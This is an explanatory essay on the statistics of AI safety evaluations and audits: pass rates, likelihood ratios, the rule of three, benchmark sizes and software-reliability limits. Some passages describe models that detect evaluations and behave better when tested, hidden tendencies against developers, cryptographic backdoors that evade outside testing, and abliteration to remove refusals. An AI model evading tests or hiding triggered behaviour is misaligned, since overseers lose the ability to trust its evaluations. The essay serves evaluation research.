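# Whether AI evaluation and audit results can tell safe systems from unsafe ones

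## What it means for a review to tell safe from unsafe

An AI evaluation tests how an AI system behaves or what it can do. An AI audit examines a system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and ends in a reported conclusion. Both are now ordinary steps in releasing a model. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security vendor's laboratory, Kaur (2026) observes that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a new model, often in a system card. A system card is the developer's own report on a model's capabilities, tests and risks. Regulators have begun to use these results as their main evidence.

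Evaluations, audits, inspections and ratings are all reviews in a broad sense. Most reviews of AI systems end in a satisfactory result, as do most reviews of teachers, hospitals and companies. The share of reviewed subjects that receive a satisfactory result is the pass rate. A very high pass rate, such as 99 in 100, is hard to interpret because it could mean either that the systems are sound or that the reviewer misses their faults. To tell which, one has to know how the same reviewer treats systems known to be unsafe, or how many of the reviewed systems were unsafe.

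### Evaluation, audit, certificate

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems and the organisations that run them. It uses "audit" more narrowly, for a qualified party's systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. In *Audit Cards* (2025), the audit is the formal process, and the evaluation is the assessment that someone runs on the model within it. So an evaluation can simply report that a model refused 98 of 100 dangerous requests, while an audit must also determine whether 98 is enough.

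A review can tell safe systems from unsafe ones only if somebody has written down a standard beforehand, and often nobody has. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a scoping review of research on AI audits, sets three conditions for an audit: independent auditors, systematic adherence to a standard or certification, and examination of the system as a whole. Fewer than 5% of the studies it covers reference an established standard or certification, and about two thirds of the audits are concepts or proposals. If there is no standard, two auditors can reach opposite verdicts on the same system without either making a mistake.

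Certification adds a formal statement by an outsider. *What is certification?* (2021), from the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which closed in January 2026, gives the ISO definition, a "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons". An attestation, in the ISO wording that Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces, is a statement that someone has demonstrated the fulfilment of specified requirements, and it carries no legal guarantee of its own. What a certificate shows therefore depends on those requirements. Certificates most often concern management systems, according to IAF. A company can therefore hold a valid certificate for its procedures even if no one has tested its model. Auditors use the term "expectations gap" for the resulting problem, in which the public believes that an audit guarantees, for example, the absence of fraud, although the auditor's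 mandate was more limited.

### What "unsafe" can mean

A system can be unsafe because it has a dangerous capability, because it has a harmful tendency (researchers say "propensity"), or because its safeguards are weak. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) separates what a system can do from the drives and objectives that would govern how it acts. Sources classify tests of safeguards differently. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) counts them among capability evaluations, while the Georgetown research centre CSET groups them with tests of how a model affects outcomes in the world. How these tests are classified matters less than distinguishing the three faults. For example, a model might know how to make a pathogen and never volunteer the knowledge, but reveal it to a patient user who rephrases the question. A reviewer who tests only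 for harmful tendencies will correctly find none, even though the model has a dangerous capability and weak safeguards.

The method of testing also affects the result. Barnett and Thiergart report that GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities in a cybersecurity benchmark. With a different scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% over several. Kaur makes the general point that a measured harm rate depends on the combination of the model, the method of eliciting the behaviour, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol. A test can therefore show that a system is at least as dangerous as the result indicates, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.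 Some faults may be impossible to detect with any test before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an AI agent relying on outdated information, which may appear only in real use.

So before one can count how many faulty systems a review catches, one has to specify a fault and a way to decide whether a system has it. The example below assumes that someone has done this and, less realistically, knows which systems have the fault.

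### Two reviewers

Of 1,000 systems, 100 are unsafe, so the base rate is 10%. Reviewer A flags 60 of the unsafe systems and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 safe ones. Reviewer B flags ten systems, all of them unsafe.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe systems caught | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Safe systems wrongly flagged | 45 of 900 | 0 of 900 |
| Pass rate | 89.5% | 99% |
| Unsafe systems among the passes | 40 of 895 (4.5%) | 90 of 990 (9.1%) |
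| Sensitivity | 60% | 10% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 0% |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 12 | no finite value |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| AUROC | 0.775 | 0.55 |

Sensitivity is the share of unsafe systems that the reviewer flags. The false-positive rate is the share of safe systems that the reviewer flags. Medical writers usually give its complement, specificity, which is 95% for A. A review discriminates when it gives different results for safe and unsafe systems more often than chance would. Some epidemiologists would not call a procedure a "test" unless it discriminates. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) traces that view to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

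The likelihood ratio measures how much a single result should change a reader's estimate that a system is unsafe. It is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the system is safe. For a flag from A this is 0.60/0.05, or 12, and for a pass it is 0.40/0.95, or 0.42. Multiplying the starting odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the odds after the result. With a base rate of 10%, the starting odds are 1 to 9, or about 0.11. A flag from A raises them to 1.33, a probability of 57%, and a pass lowers them to 0.047, a probability of 4.5%. *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) works through the same figures for a blood sugar test and diabetes, so A is about as good as a plausible medical test.

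B's pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/1.00, so it barely changes the estimate of risk. Someone who believed before the review that a system had a 10% chance of being unsafe would believe afterwards that it had a 9.1% chance. It would take about eight passes from B to equal one from A, assuming that B's misses are independent from one review to the next, which they probably would not be. B never flags a safe system, however, so a flag from B is conclusive even though a pass is weak evidence.

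Accuracy does not show any of this. A judges 915 of the 1,000 systems correctly and B judges 910, while someone who passed every system without reviewing it would judge 900 correctly.

The share of passed systems that are safe is also a poor guide, because it depends on how common unsafe systems are. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman et al., 2021) explains that a given test's sensitivity and specificity stay roughly stable, while the meaning of an individual result changes with how common the disease is. If only 10 of the 1,000 systems were unsafe, B, still catching one in ten, would catch one. Of the 999 systems that passed, 990 would be safe, or 99.1%, compared with 99.0% if every system were approved without review.

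Red teams, groups who attack a system on purpose to find its faults, usually publish an attack success rate. This figure has a related defect because it covers only one side of the comparison. Kaur imagines a procedure that draws harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones. Despite this high success rate, a failed attack gives no evidence of safety, since it is equally likely against either kind of model. If the procedure worked on only 10% of the safe models, a failed attack would have a likelihood ratio of one ninth, which is far stronger evidence than a pass from A.

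Many reviews first produce a score, and somebody then chooses the cut-off that turns it into a verdict. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) describes the score without depending on any one cut-off. It is the chance that a random unsafe system gets a riskier score than a random safe one, as *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* explains for patients. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. To get the values in the table, we treat A's and B's verdicts as scores with two possible values and count a tie as half.

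The AUROC is also useful because a lenient review may have a badly placed cut-off or a score that ranks systems poorly. Monaghan and colleagues describe a prostate cancer measure that, at a low cut-off, catches 99.6% of significant cancers and flags 97% of the men without one. At a high cut-off, the same measure catches 72% and flags 43%. If B has a good score but set its cut-off after the ten worst systems, it can become a useful reviewer by moving the cut-off. If its score cannot rank the other 990, no cut-off will help. A high AUROC does not make up for a bad cut-off, however. *ROC Analyses Based on Measuring Evidence Using the Relative Belief Ratio* points out that a test's usefulness in practice still depends on the cut-off and the errors that come with it.

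### What a pass rate can prove

Outside such examples, nobody has the full table, and often the only public figure is the share of subjects that the review flagged.

Edwards and colleagues give the identity that connects it to the rest:

flagged share = sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)

The last term cannot be negative. Drop it, and what remains on the right is at most the flagged share. Divide by the base rate:

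sensitivity ≤ flagged share ÷ base rate

B flagged 1% of systems and the base rate was 10%, so B's sensitivity cannot exceed 10%. B reached that bound because every system it flagged was unsafe. False flags would have put its sensitivity below the bound. A reviewer who flagged ten systems at random would have the same pass rate as B but would catch only one unsafe system on average. For A the bound is 105%, so it does not limit A's sensitivity.

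The bound depends on the base rate, which complaints about lenient reviews tend to overlook. If half of all systems are unsafe, a reviewer who passes 99% has a sensitivity of at most 2%. If one in fifty is unsafe, the sensitivity is at most 50%. If one in a hundred is unsafe, that reviewer may be perfect. Anyone who argues that reviewers can't be looking because they pass nearly everyone is assuming something about how many systems are unsafe, and should give some evidence for it.

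The evidence has to come from outside the review, because the bound always comes out at 100% if one takes the base rate from the reviewer's own flags. *Confidence bounds for the sensitivity lack of a less specific diagnostic test* (2010) warns that inferring a test's sensitivity can be "next to impossible" without a suitable way to determine the true states. One can estimate the base rate by correcting the flagged share for the test's error rates, but this requires already knowing the sensitivity, which is what is in dispute. Even with that knowledge, the corrected estimate can be imprecise. Edwards and colleagues apply the correction to an HIV survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women tested positive. It lowers the raw share of 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, which was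 estimated from 32 people.

The base rate must also concern the same fault and the same population as the flags. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a competition that found over 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 production AI systems. If "unsafe" means that a determined attacker can get past the guardrails, the base rate may well be close to 100%, and a reviewer who passed 99% of systems would then be missing nearly all the unsafe ones. There is no comparable estimate for a hidden tendency to act against the developer. Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the field lacked even theoretical approaches to measuring such tendencies. Without a base rate for that fault, a 99% pass rate can't show whether the reviewer is missing unsafe systems, so it supports neither the reviewer's defenders nor the critics.

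### Three explanations of a high pass rate

When nearly every system passes a review, the systems may have been safe from the start, their developers may have fixed them before the final verdict, or the reviewer may have missed failures or not reported them.

The arithmetic changes if developers repair flagged systems before the results are published. Suppose A reports privately to the developers, who fix the 60 unsafe systems it caught. A then clears the 45 false alarms on a second look and publishes only the final results. Its pass rate is now 100%, higher than B's, and 4% of the systems it approved are unsafe. If B's ten flags had led to repairs in the same way, 9% of its approved systems would be unsafe. A has done far more good than B, but readers can't tell that from the published verdicts. Anyone who applied the bound to A's final results would conclude that A had caught nothing. The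 flagged share has to come from the first submission, before any repairs.

A review's corrective function is its power to get faults found and repaired, or faulty systems restricted or withdrawn. This is separate from its ability to tell safe systems from unsafe ones. Even a review that sorts systems perfectly changes nothing if no one acts on the result. A review can also improve systems without leaving a failing grade on record, as happened when, according to Brundage and colleagues, testing by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety issues that developers then addressed before release. They add that developers who expect an independent review may invest in safeguards earlier, in which case some of the correction happens before the review begins. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) prefers the word "assurance" because "audit"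 has retrospective and punitive connotations and the aim should be continuous improvement.

The explanations predict different things, so the right data can separate them:

- If the subjects were sound from the start, a more searching examination of a random sample of the approved ones will find few faults, and few will turn up later in use. The sample matters, since faults that surface by accident are a biased selection.
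- If developers made repairs, there should be a dated record of the first findings, the changes and the retest. The retest needs fresh material. Kaur makes it a condition of any safety evaluation that a pass reflect a real property of the system and not its "having learned to pass", and a developer who patches only the prompts that failed will satisfy a reviewer who reuses them.
- If the reviewer misses failures, positive controls will show it. These are systems known to have the defect, often because someone planted it on purpose, and the share that the reviewer flags is a direct estimate of sensitivity. Clean controls, systems known to lack the defect, do the same for false alarms.

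A reviewer could find every defect planted as a positive control, tell only the client, and publish only passing results, so we need separate evidence of whether reviewers withhold findings. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely allows an outsider to judge whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. Detecting withholding would require comparing the reviewer's private findings with the published report. It would also require a list of every review that began, including those that never led to a report.

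## Statistical theory: how much a clean result can show

Suppose a reviewer sends 520 harmful requests to a model that nobody has patched for them, the model refuses every one, and nobody withholds any findings. This is a clean result, meaning that the testers observed no failure. The model might still fail on the 521st request. With some assumptions about how the requests relate to each other, statisticians can calculate how often it might fail, and the answer depends mostly on how rare the harm is.

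### Zero failures in n trials

Let p be the model's harm rate, the share of requests of this kind that it would answer harmfully. If the requests are independent, the probability that it gives no harmful answers to n requests is (1 − p)^n. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore has a 59.4% chance (0.999^520) of passing a 520-request test without a harmful answer. Kaur calls this chance of passing the probability of false certification. She uses 520 because it is the size of AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests.

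The conventional upper bound on the harm rate is the rate at which a clean result would have a 5% probability. For a harm rate p and n requests, solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 520 requests, the bound is 0.57%, or one in 174.

The bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is very nearly −p. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this approximation, known as the rule of three, in a medical journal in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who report no complications from an operation, provided they have more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a complication can put the upper bound on the risk at 3%, which would still be a high risk for an injury as serious as a severed bile duct.

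The 95% attached to such a bound means that a model with a harm rate of 0.57% or more would come out clean at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that this model has a 95% chance of a harm rate below 0.57%. Calculating that chance requires a starting estimate, as it did for the passes of reviewers A and B. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using a cautious upper bound in a later calculation may backfire, and advises analysts to state what they already believed. For example, a company that took 0.57% as its best estimate would plan for 5,700 harmful answers per million harmful requests, even though the model might give none.

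### The likelihood ratio of a clean result

Kaur compares two hypotheses about the model. If it is unsafe, its harm rate is p_u. If it is acceptable, its harm rate is p_s, which is lower. The two hypotheses give a clean result over n trials with probabilities (1 − p_u)^n and (1 − p_s)^n, so the likelihood ratio of a clean result is

[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n

In her examples p_s is half of p_u, because a 50% reduction is the improvement most commonly claimed in safety reports. If a model refuses all 520 prompts and p_u is 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 0.77. That is weaker evidence than a pass from reviewer A (0.42) and a little stronger than one from reviewer B (0.90). It would lower a 10% estimate that the model is unsafe to 7.9%. If p_u is 1 in 100, the same 520 refusals give a ratio of 0.073 and would lower the 10% estimate to 0.8%.

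One can also run the formula backwards to find how many prompts a clean result needs:

| What the clean result should achieve | Harm rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keep false certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
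| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

These numbers come from a security vendor, but readers can check them with the two formulas above and a pocket calculator. Kaur does not claim that the mathematics is new.

The first column is evidence against critics who think safety benchmarks are close to worthless. If an unsafe model would fail on one request in a hundred, AdvBench is large enough for the first three rows, and seven of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined have the 299 prompts needed for the second. The benchmarks do much worse at the lower harm rates in the other columns. The largest of the eight suites, SafetyBench, has 2,100 items, which is enough only for the first row at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, and it is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that isn't designed to draw out harmful answers. At 1 in 100,000, a model would pass AdvBench without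 a failure 99.5% of the time.

Kaur assumes that nobody could feasibly run more than 100,000 independent prompts. With that many, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. She doesn't claim that help with biological or chemical weapons is this rare, because nobody has good measurements. Rates this low can still matter. A service that received ten million such requests a day would give 100 harmful answers a day at a rate of 1 in 100,000.

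Her choice to set p_s at half of p_u matters less than the choice of column, since the first and last columns differ by a factor of a thousand. If the acceptable model never produced the harm, the numbers in the likelihood-ratio rows would roughly halve. If its harm rate were 90% of the unsafe model's, they would grow about fivefold.

The row a reviewer needs depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. Release is then justified only if the odds that the model is unsafe are below 1 to 100. If the odds start even, the reviewer needs the bottom row. If they start at 1 to 9, as with the 10% base rate, they have to fall only about elevenfold, and at a harm rate of 1 in 100 about 480 prompts are enough.

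A single failure can also be weak evidence that a model is unsafe. Kaur calculates that when the unsafe model's harm rate, p_u, is 1 in 100, a clean run of AdvBench provides 1.4 times as much evidence of safety as a run with one harmful answer. Both results favour the acceptable model, because the unsafe model should give about five harmful answers in 520 and the acceptable one two or three. A single harmful answer counts against the model only when p_u is below about 1 in 375.

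All of this concerns how often a model does harm. If a single instance would be a catastrophe, evaluators need to know whether the model can produce the harmful output at all. One reproduced failure is nearly conclusive evidence that it can, but when failures are rare, a clean result is very little evidence that it can't.

### Comparing two models

Developers often want to show that a new model is safer than the old one. This is harder than bounding one model's harm rate. The relevant quantity is power, the chance that a comparison detects a real difference.

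Kaur simulated comparisons between a model with a 1% harm rate and one with half that rate, with 8,000 runs for each test size. A test the size of AdvBench detected the difference 22.6% of the time, one the size of HarmBench (400 prompts) 18.7%, and one with 2,100 items 59.3%. Detecting it 80% of the time, the usual standard, takes about 3,679 prompts per model for a one-sided test and 4,670 for a two-sided test. The textbook formula for comparing two proportions gives the same one-sided figure, so it isn't an artifact of the simulation.

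The comparison is so demanding because chance can hide the difference between the models. On AdvBench, the worse model should produce about 5.2 harmful answers and the better one 2.6. Chance alone typically moves the difference between two such counts by about 2.8, which is more than the expected difference of 2.6.

A developer who relied on AdvBench would therefore miss a real halving of the harm rate more than three-quarters of the time. They would miss a doubling in a new model about as often, which is more worrying. The suites are better at detecting changes in common harms. At a harm rate of 8%, four of the eight have adequate power.

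### Related prompts and uneven models

The formulas above treat every prompt as an independent trial, but benchmarks often consist of a modest number of requests, each worded in several ways. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next, so the second refusal adds little evidence.

Survey statisticians correct for correlation within families of prompts with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the average number of prompts in a family, and ρ, the intra-cluster correlation, measures how alike the outcomes within a family are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With families of 10 and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts have an effective sample size of about 274. With families of 25 and the same ρ, the design effect is 3.4 and the effective sample size is about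 153. Kaur points out that using the effective sample size in the formula for a clean result is an approximation, and that a proper calculation should model the correlation directly. With either method, correlation makes a false clean result more likely.

Suppose a test's 520 prompts consist of 52 requests, each paraphrased ten ways, and the model treats all ten paraphrases of a request alike. The tester has then run only 52 independent trials, so a clean result puts the upper bound on the harm rate across requests at 5.6%, about ten times the bound for 520 independent trials.

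Repeated sampling causes the same problem. Kaur reports that Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 described 328 prompts, four of which drew an answer judged worse than a fixed refusal. The 95% confidence interval for the harm rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers had sampled five answers for each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card did not include the number of harmful answers. For one of the four prompts, about half of the sampled answers were harmful. Users receive answers, so the harm rate per answer is what matters to them, but nobody can calculate it from the card.

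The second assumption is that all unsafe models share one harm rate. Suppose instead that half of them fail on 1 request in 100 and the other half on 1 in 100,000. Their average harm rate is about 0.5%, and if every unsafe model had that rate, only 7% would pass a test of 520 prompts. In the mixed population 50% pass, because the test catches nearly all of the first group and almost none of the second. Increasing the test to 2,100 prompts lowers the share that pass only to 49%. A clean result in this population can roughly halve the odds that the model is unsafe, but further prompts then lower the odds very little until their number becomes very large. Real populations of models probably do vary like this, so the table above is best read as a minimum.

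### Campaigns instead of prompts

A skilled attacker tries something, sees how the model responds, and adjusts, rather than working through a fixed list. Kaur extends the likelihood ratio to this adaptive procedure by replacing the two harm rates with two success rates. Let q1 be the probability that one attempt with the procedure draws out the harm if the model is unsafe (the sensitivity), and q0 the probability that it does so if the model is acceptable (the false-positive rate). The likelihood ratio of n failed attempts is [(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]^n.

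Kaur measures the result in bits, where each bit of evidence halves the odds. For the attack described earlier, with a q1 of 0.9 and a q0 of 0.1, a failed campaign gives 3.17 bits. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match this at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If q0 is also 0.9, a failed campaign gives no evidence. If q0 is 0.85, five failed campaigns give 2.92 bits in total, less than one campaign gives when q0 is 0.1. A tester can therefore often gain more evidence from a better procedure than from a longer list of prompts. These rates are illustrative, and Kaur did not measure them on any real procedure.

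Counting the messages in a campaign as separate trials would inflate the evidence. An expert who sends 100 messages, each depending on the reply to the last, has run one trial. A second trial requires a fresh start with a different operator or random seed.

Fresh campaigns are not necessarily independent, even if their operators are. A q1 of 0.9 could mean that each campaign has a 90% chance of exposing any given unsafe model, so three campaigns would miss only one unsafe model in a thousand. It could also mean that every campaign exposes the same nine unsafe models in ten and never exposes the tenth. Three campaigns would then miss one in ten, and so would thirty. Distinguishing these cases requires repeating the campaign on several models known to be unsafe and checking whether it keeps missing the same ones.

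Measuring q1 requires positive controls, and measuring q0 requires clean controls, which are harder to obtain because someone has to establish that a model is acceptable. If q0 is uncertain, using the highest plausible value is cautious because it gives the lowest estimate of the evidence's strength. If a model recognises the test and behaves better under evaluation, but the positive control does not, the measured q1 is too high for that model and a clean result is weaker evidence than the formula indicates.

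### From test prompts to real use

Even an ideal sample bounds the harm rate only for the kind of input the testers sampled. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow. A customer in a snowy region meets snow on nearly every trip, so the test results give almost no information about that customer's risk.

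Kaur makes the general point that a clean test places no upper bound on harm in use without an assumption about how the test inputs relate to the inputs in use. The inputs on which a model fails can be arbitrarily rare in the test and arbitrarily common in use.

One such assumption is that no type of input is more than a fixed number of times as common in use as in the test. If that number is ten, the harm rate in use is at most ten times the harm rate in the test, and AdvBench's bound of 0.57% becomes 5.7%. If some type of input occurs in use but never in the test, no number is large enough. The bound also assumes that the model responds to an input the same way in both settings, which fails if the model can detect that it is being tested.

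Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared wording, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real queries. This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary traffic, but their designers wanted them to resemble attacks. No one knows whether they do, because there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

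A clean result shows even less when the test uses a stand-in for the dangerous task. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list the assumptions needed for a clean result to support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The evaluators must have thought of every relevant route to harm, a model that fails the stand-in task must be unable to do the real one, and the evaluators must have drawn out the model's full ability. Testing more prompts would not help establish any of these assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify them for misuse by people, since domain experts can anticipate much of what people would try. They see no way at present to justify them for an AI system acting on its own, which might find a route to harm that doesn't require the abilities the stand-in task tests.

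Srivastava, in a preprint from Johns Hopkins University, calculates how badly a tester can go wrong. Let ε be the share of test inputs that trigger the unsafe behaviour, δ the share in use, m the number of test inputs, and L the difference in average harm between triggering and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then for any method of estimating the harm in use, the expected error in the worse of two cases, a safe model and an unsafe one, is at least

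(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

The safe and unsafe models give identical answers except on triggering inputs. A tester who samples m inputs, each with probability ε of being a trigger, has a (1 − ε)^m chance of seeing no triggers, and can then only guess which model it is. If ε is 1 in 1,000, m is 520, half of the inputs the model receives in use are triggers and L is 1, the expected error is at least 7.4 percentage points. At the same ε, the tester needs 2,996 inputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one trigger, which agrees with Kaur's table apart from rounding. But ε is unknown, so no tester can be sure of having sampled enough.

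### The older argument from software reliability

Software engineers met the same limit in the early 1990s. Aviation rules required some systems on civil aircraft to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked what a period without failures could show about such a requirement. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer with no prior opinion about it. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of a further t hours without one is then t₀/(t₀ + t), so there is an even chance of another t₀ hours without a failure. If the same reasoning is applied to prompts, after 520 clean answers there would be a roughly even chance that the next 520 would also be clean.

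To have even odds of seeing a billion hours without failure, this observer would already need to have watched a billion such hours, or about 114,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) reached a similar figure using classical statistics. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the first failure would take over a million years to appear with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They also assumed that the probability of failure is constant, and noted that even more testing would be needed if it changed.

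An observer who starts with strong beliefs can be more confident, but those beliefs need their own support, such as the developer's record. If a development method has produced n successful systems out of n, and the observer had no earlier opinion, Littlewood and Strigini give the probability that the next one succeeds as (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten safe models in a row would therefore justify a probability of 11/12, or 92%, that the next is safe. Even that figure assumes the next model resembles the earlier ones, which is doubtful when each is much more capable than the last.

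Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid the problem either, because the faults that cause failures most often are found and removed first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the system less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the mean time to the next failure was 289 units after 6,380 units of testing, and only 1,054 after 74,364 units. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and gaining confidence that it hasn't takes another long run without failures.

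AI testers have an advantage over aviation engineers because they can run many copies of a model at once, without waiting for real flights. Butler and Finelli accepted that 16 days of testing could show that a system met a very strict requirement if the system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that faster computers had made enormous simulated tests feasible, but argued that the doubt is then about the test equipment and the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether an output is correct.

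For language models, the oracle is usually a scoring rule, often applied by another model. If the rule flags only half of the harmful answers, a tester needs twice as many prompts for the same assurance. If it never detects some type of harm, no number of prompts will reveal that harm. A stricter rule that also counts borderline answers raises the observable rate, which makes a clean result more informative about borderline answers but not about clearly harmful ones.

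Engineers never fully settled what to do about systems they couldn't validate by testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini say the limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the evidence one can collect and how much testing is practical. They reject the fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, that readers often attribute to their 1993 paper.

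### Whether adaptive testing escapes the limit

Kaur says her bound would be overturned by a form of adaptive testing that finds rare harms with far fewer attempts than the table requires, so that a harm ten times rarer no longer takes ten times as many attempts to find. This seems likely for some faults. When a model partly answers a dangerous question, the tester learns what to try next. GPT-4 Turbo exploited far more software flaws with a better scaffold, which repeating the test with the old scaffold would never have shown. The better procedure has a higher q1, which the tester still has to measure.

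Adaptive testing helps less if the model knows it is being tested. Kaur considers a model that recognises an evaluation and adopts a single policy for all of it. Every answer then follows from that policy, and further questions mainly reveal more about it. She offers this as a reason to think adaptive testing won't easily escape her bound, but acknowledges that it isn't a proof.

Srivastava proves a limit for a worst case. The triggering inputs are scattered by a hash function, a rule that spreads them so evenly that earlier answers don't help the tester find one. Each question then has the same chance ε of hitting a trigger, however the tester chooses it, so the tester's chance of finding one in m questions is at most mε.

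The minimum error that the theorem guarantees is tiny, because in this construction the triggers are on average as rare in use as in the test. With an ε of 1 in 1,000 and 125 questions, the theorem guarantees an error of at least 0.02 percentage points. It does not show that adaptive testers overlook large risks.

Srivastava needs a secret key to make triggers that are impossible to find in testing but common in use. In another construction, the model therefore misbehaves only when an input contains a matching code, which anyone with the key can produce at will. A tester without the key would have to break the cipher. The result depends on standard but unproven assumptions in cryptography, and it fails if the tester can compute matching codes some other way. It is a good reason to doubt that outside testing could ever rule out a deliberately hidden backdoor. It gives much less reason to expect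 such a fault to arise by accident, and Srivastava says that his bounds don't imply that typical trained models behave like this.

His proposed remedy is a probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity and flags triggering inputs. He gives a sample size that is supposed to guarantee an accurate estimate of the harm in use, but a hand calculation shows that it doesn't. If 10% of inputs are triggers, and every trigger causes harm while no other input does, the true harm rate is 10%. With a probe that is right 90% of the time on both triggering and other inputs, the preprint's correction formulas return 1.2%, even with unlimited data.

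The comparison with outside testing is also uneven, because only the tester with the probe receives a sample of inputs from real use. An outside tester who had the same inputs and could recognise a harmful answer would encounter the triggers as often as users do and could count the failures.

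## Validation studies: whether AI safety tests respond to known differences

Kaur's q1 and q0 are an attack's success rates against unsafe and acceptable models, respectively. Measuring them requires running the attack on models that already differ in a known way.

### Telling a model from its altered twin

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, did something close to this with SimpleAudit, their open-source tool for comparing the safety of language models. They had in mind a Norwegian public agency that must choose a model when no labelled safety benchmark exists for its language and sector. In each test, an auditor model writes the user's side of a conversation, the target model answers, and a judge model grades the severity of any failure on five levels. The tool averages the grades into a score from 0 to 100, where higher means safer.

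The study created a known difference by comparing ordinary models with "abliterated" versions of them. Abliteration removes the direction in a model's internal activity that produces refusals, while leaving its other abilities much the same. The target models came in three sizes (4, 9 and 35 billion parameters), and each version was tested ten times on the same eight Norwegian scenarios. With a 122-billion-parameter model as both auditor and judge, the AUROC was 1.00, 0.98 and 1.00 for the three sizes. It stayed at 0.89 or above when the 35-billion-parameter model replaced it in either role.

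These AUROCs compare runs, whereas the ones for reviewers A and B compare systems. Ten runs of an ordinary model and ten of its twin make 100 pairs, so 0.98 means about two pairs came out in the wrong order. The result shows that SimpleAudit can distinguish three particular models from their altered twins, but not how well it would sort a hundred unfamiliar models, which would differ in many other ways.

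A tool could separate ordinary models from their abliterated twins even if its scores depended mostly on which models served as auditor and judge. Gautam and colleagues therefore varied the target, auditor and judge, and calculated how much of the variation in scores each one explained after allowing for the other two. The target explained the most (0.52), followed by the auditor (0.28) and the judge (0.25). (Shares calculated this way can add up to more than 1.) The pattern was similar when they analysed the ordinary and abliterated models separately, so the target's lead doesn't come only from the contrast between twins. Still, the auditor and judge matter enough that a score is hard to interpret without knowing which models filled those roles.

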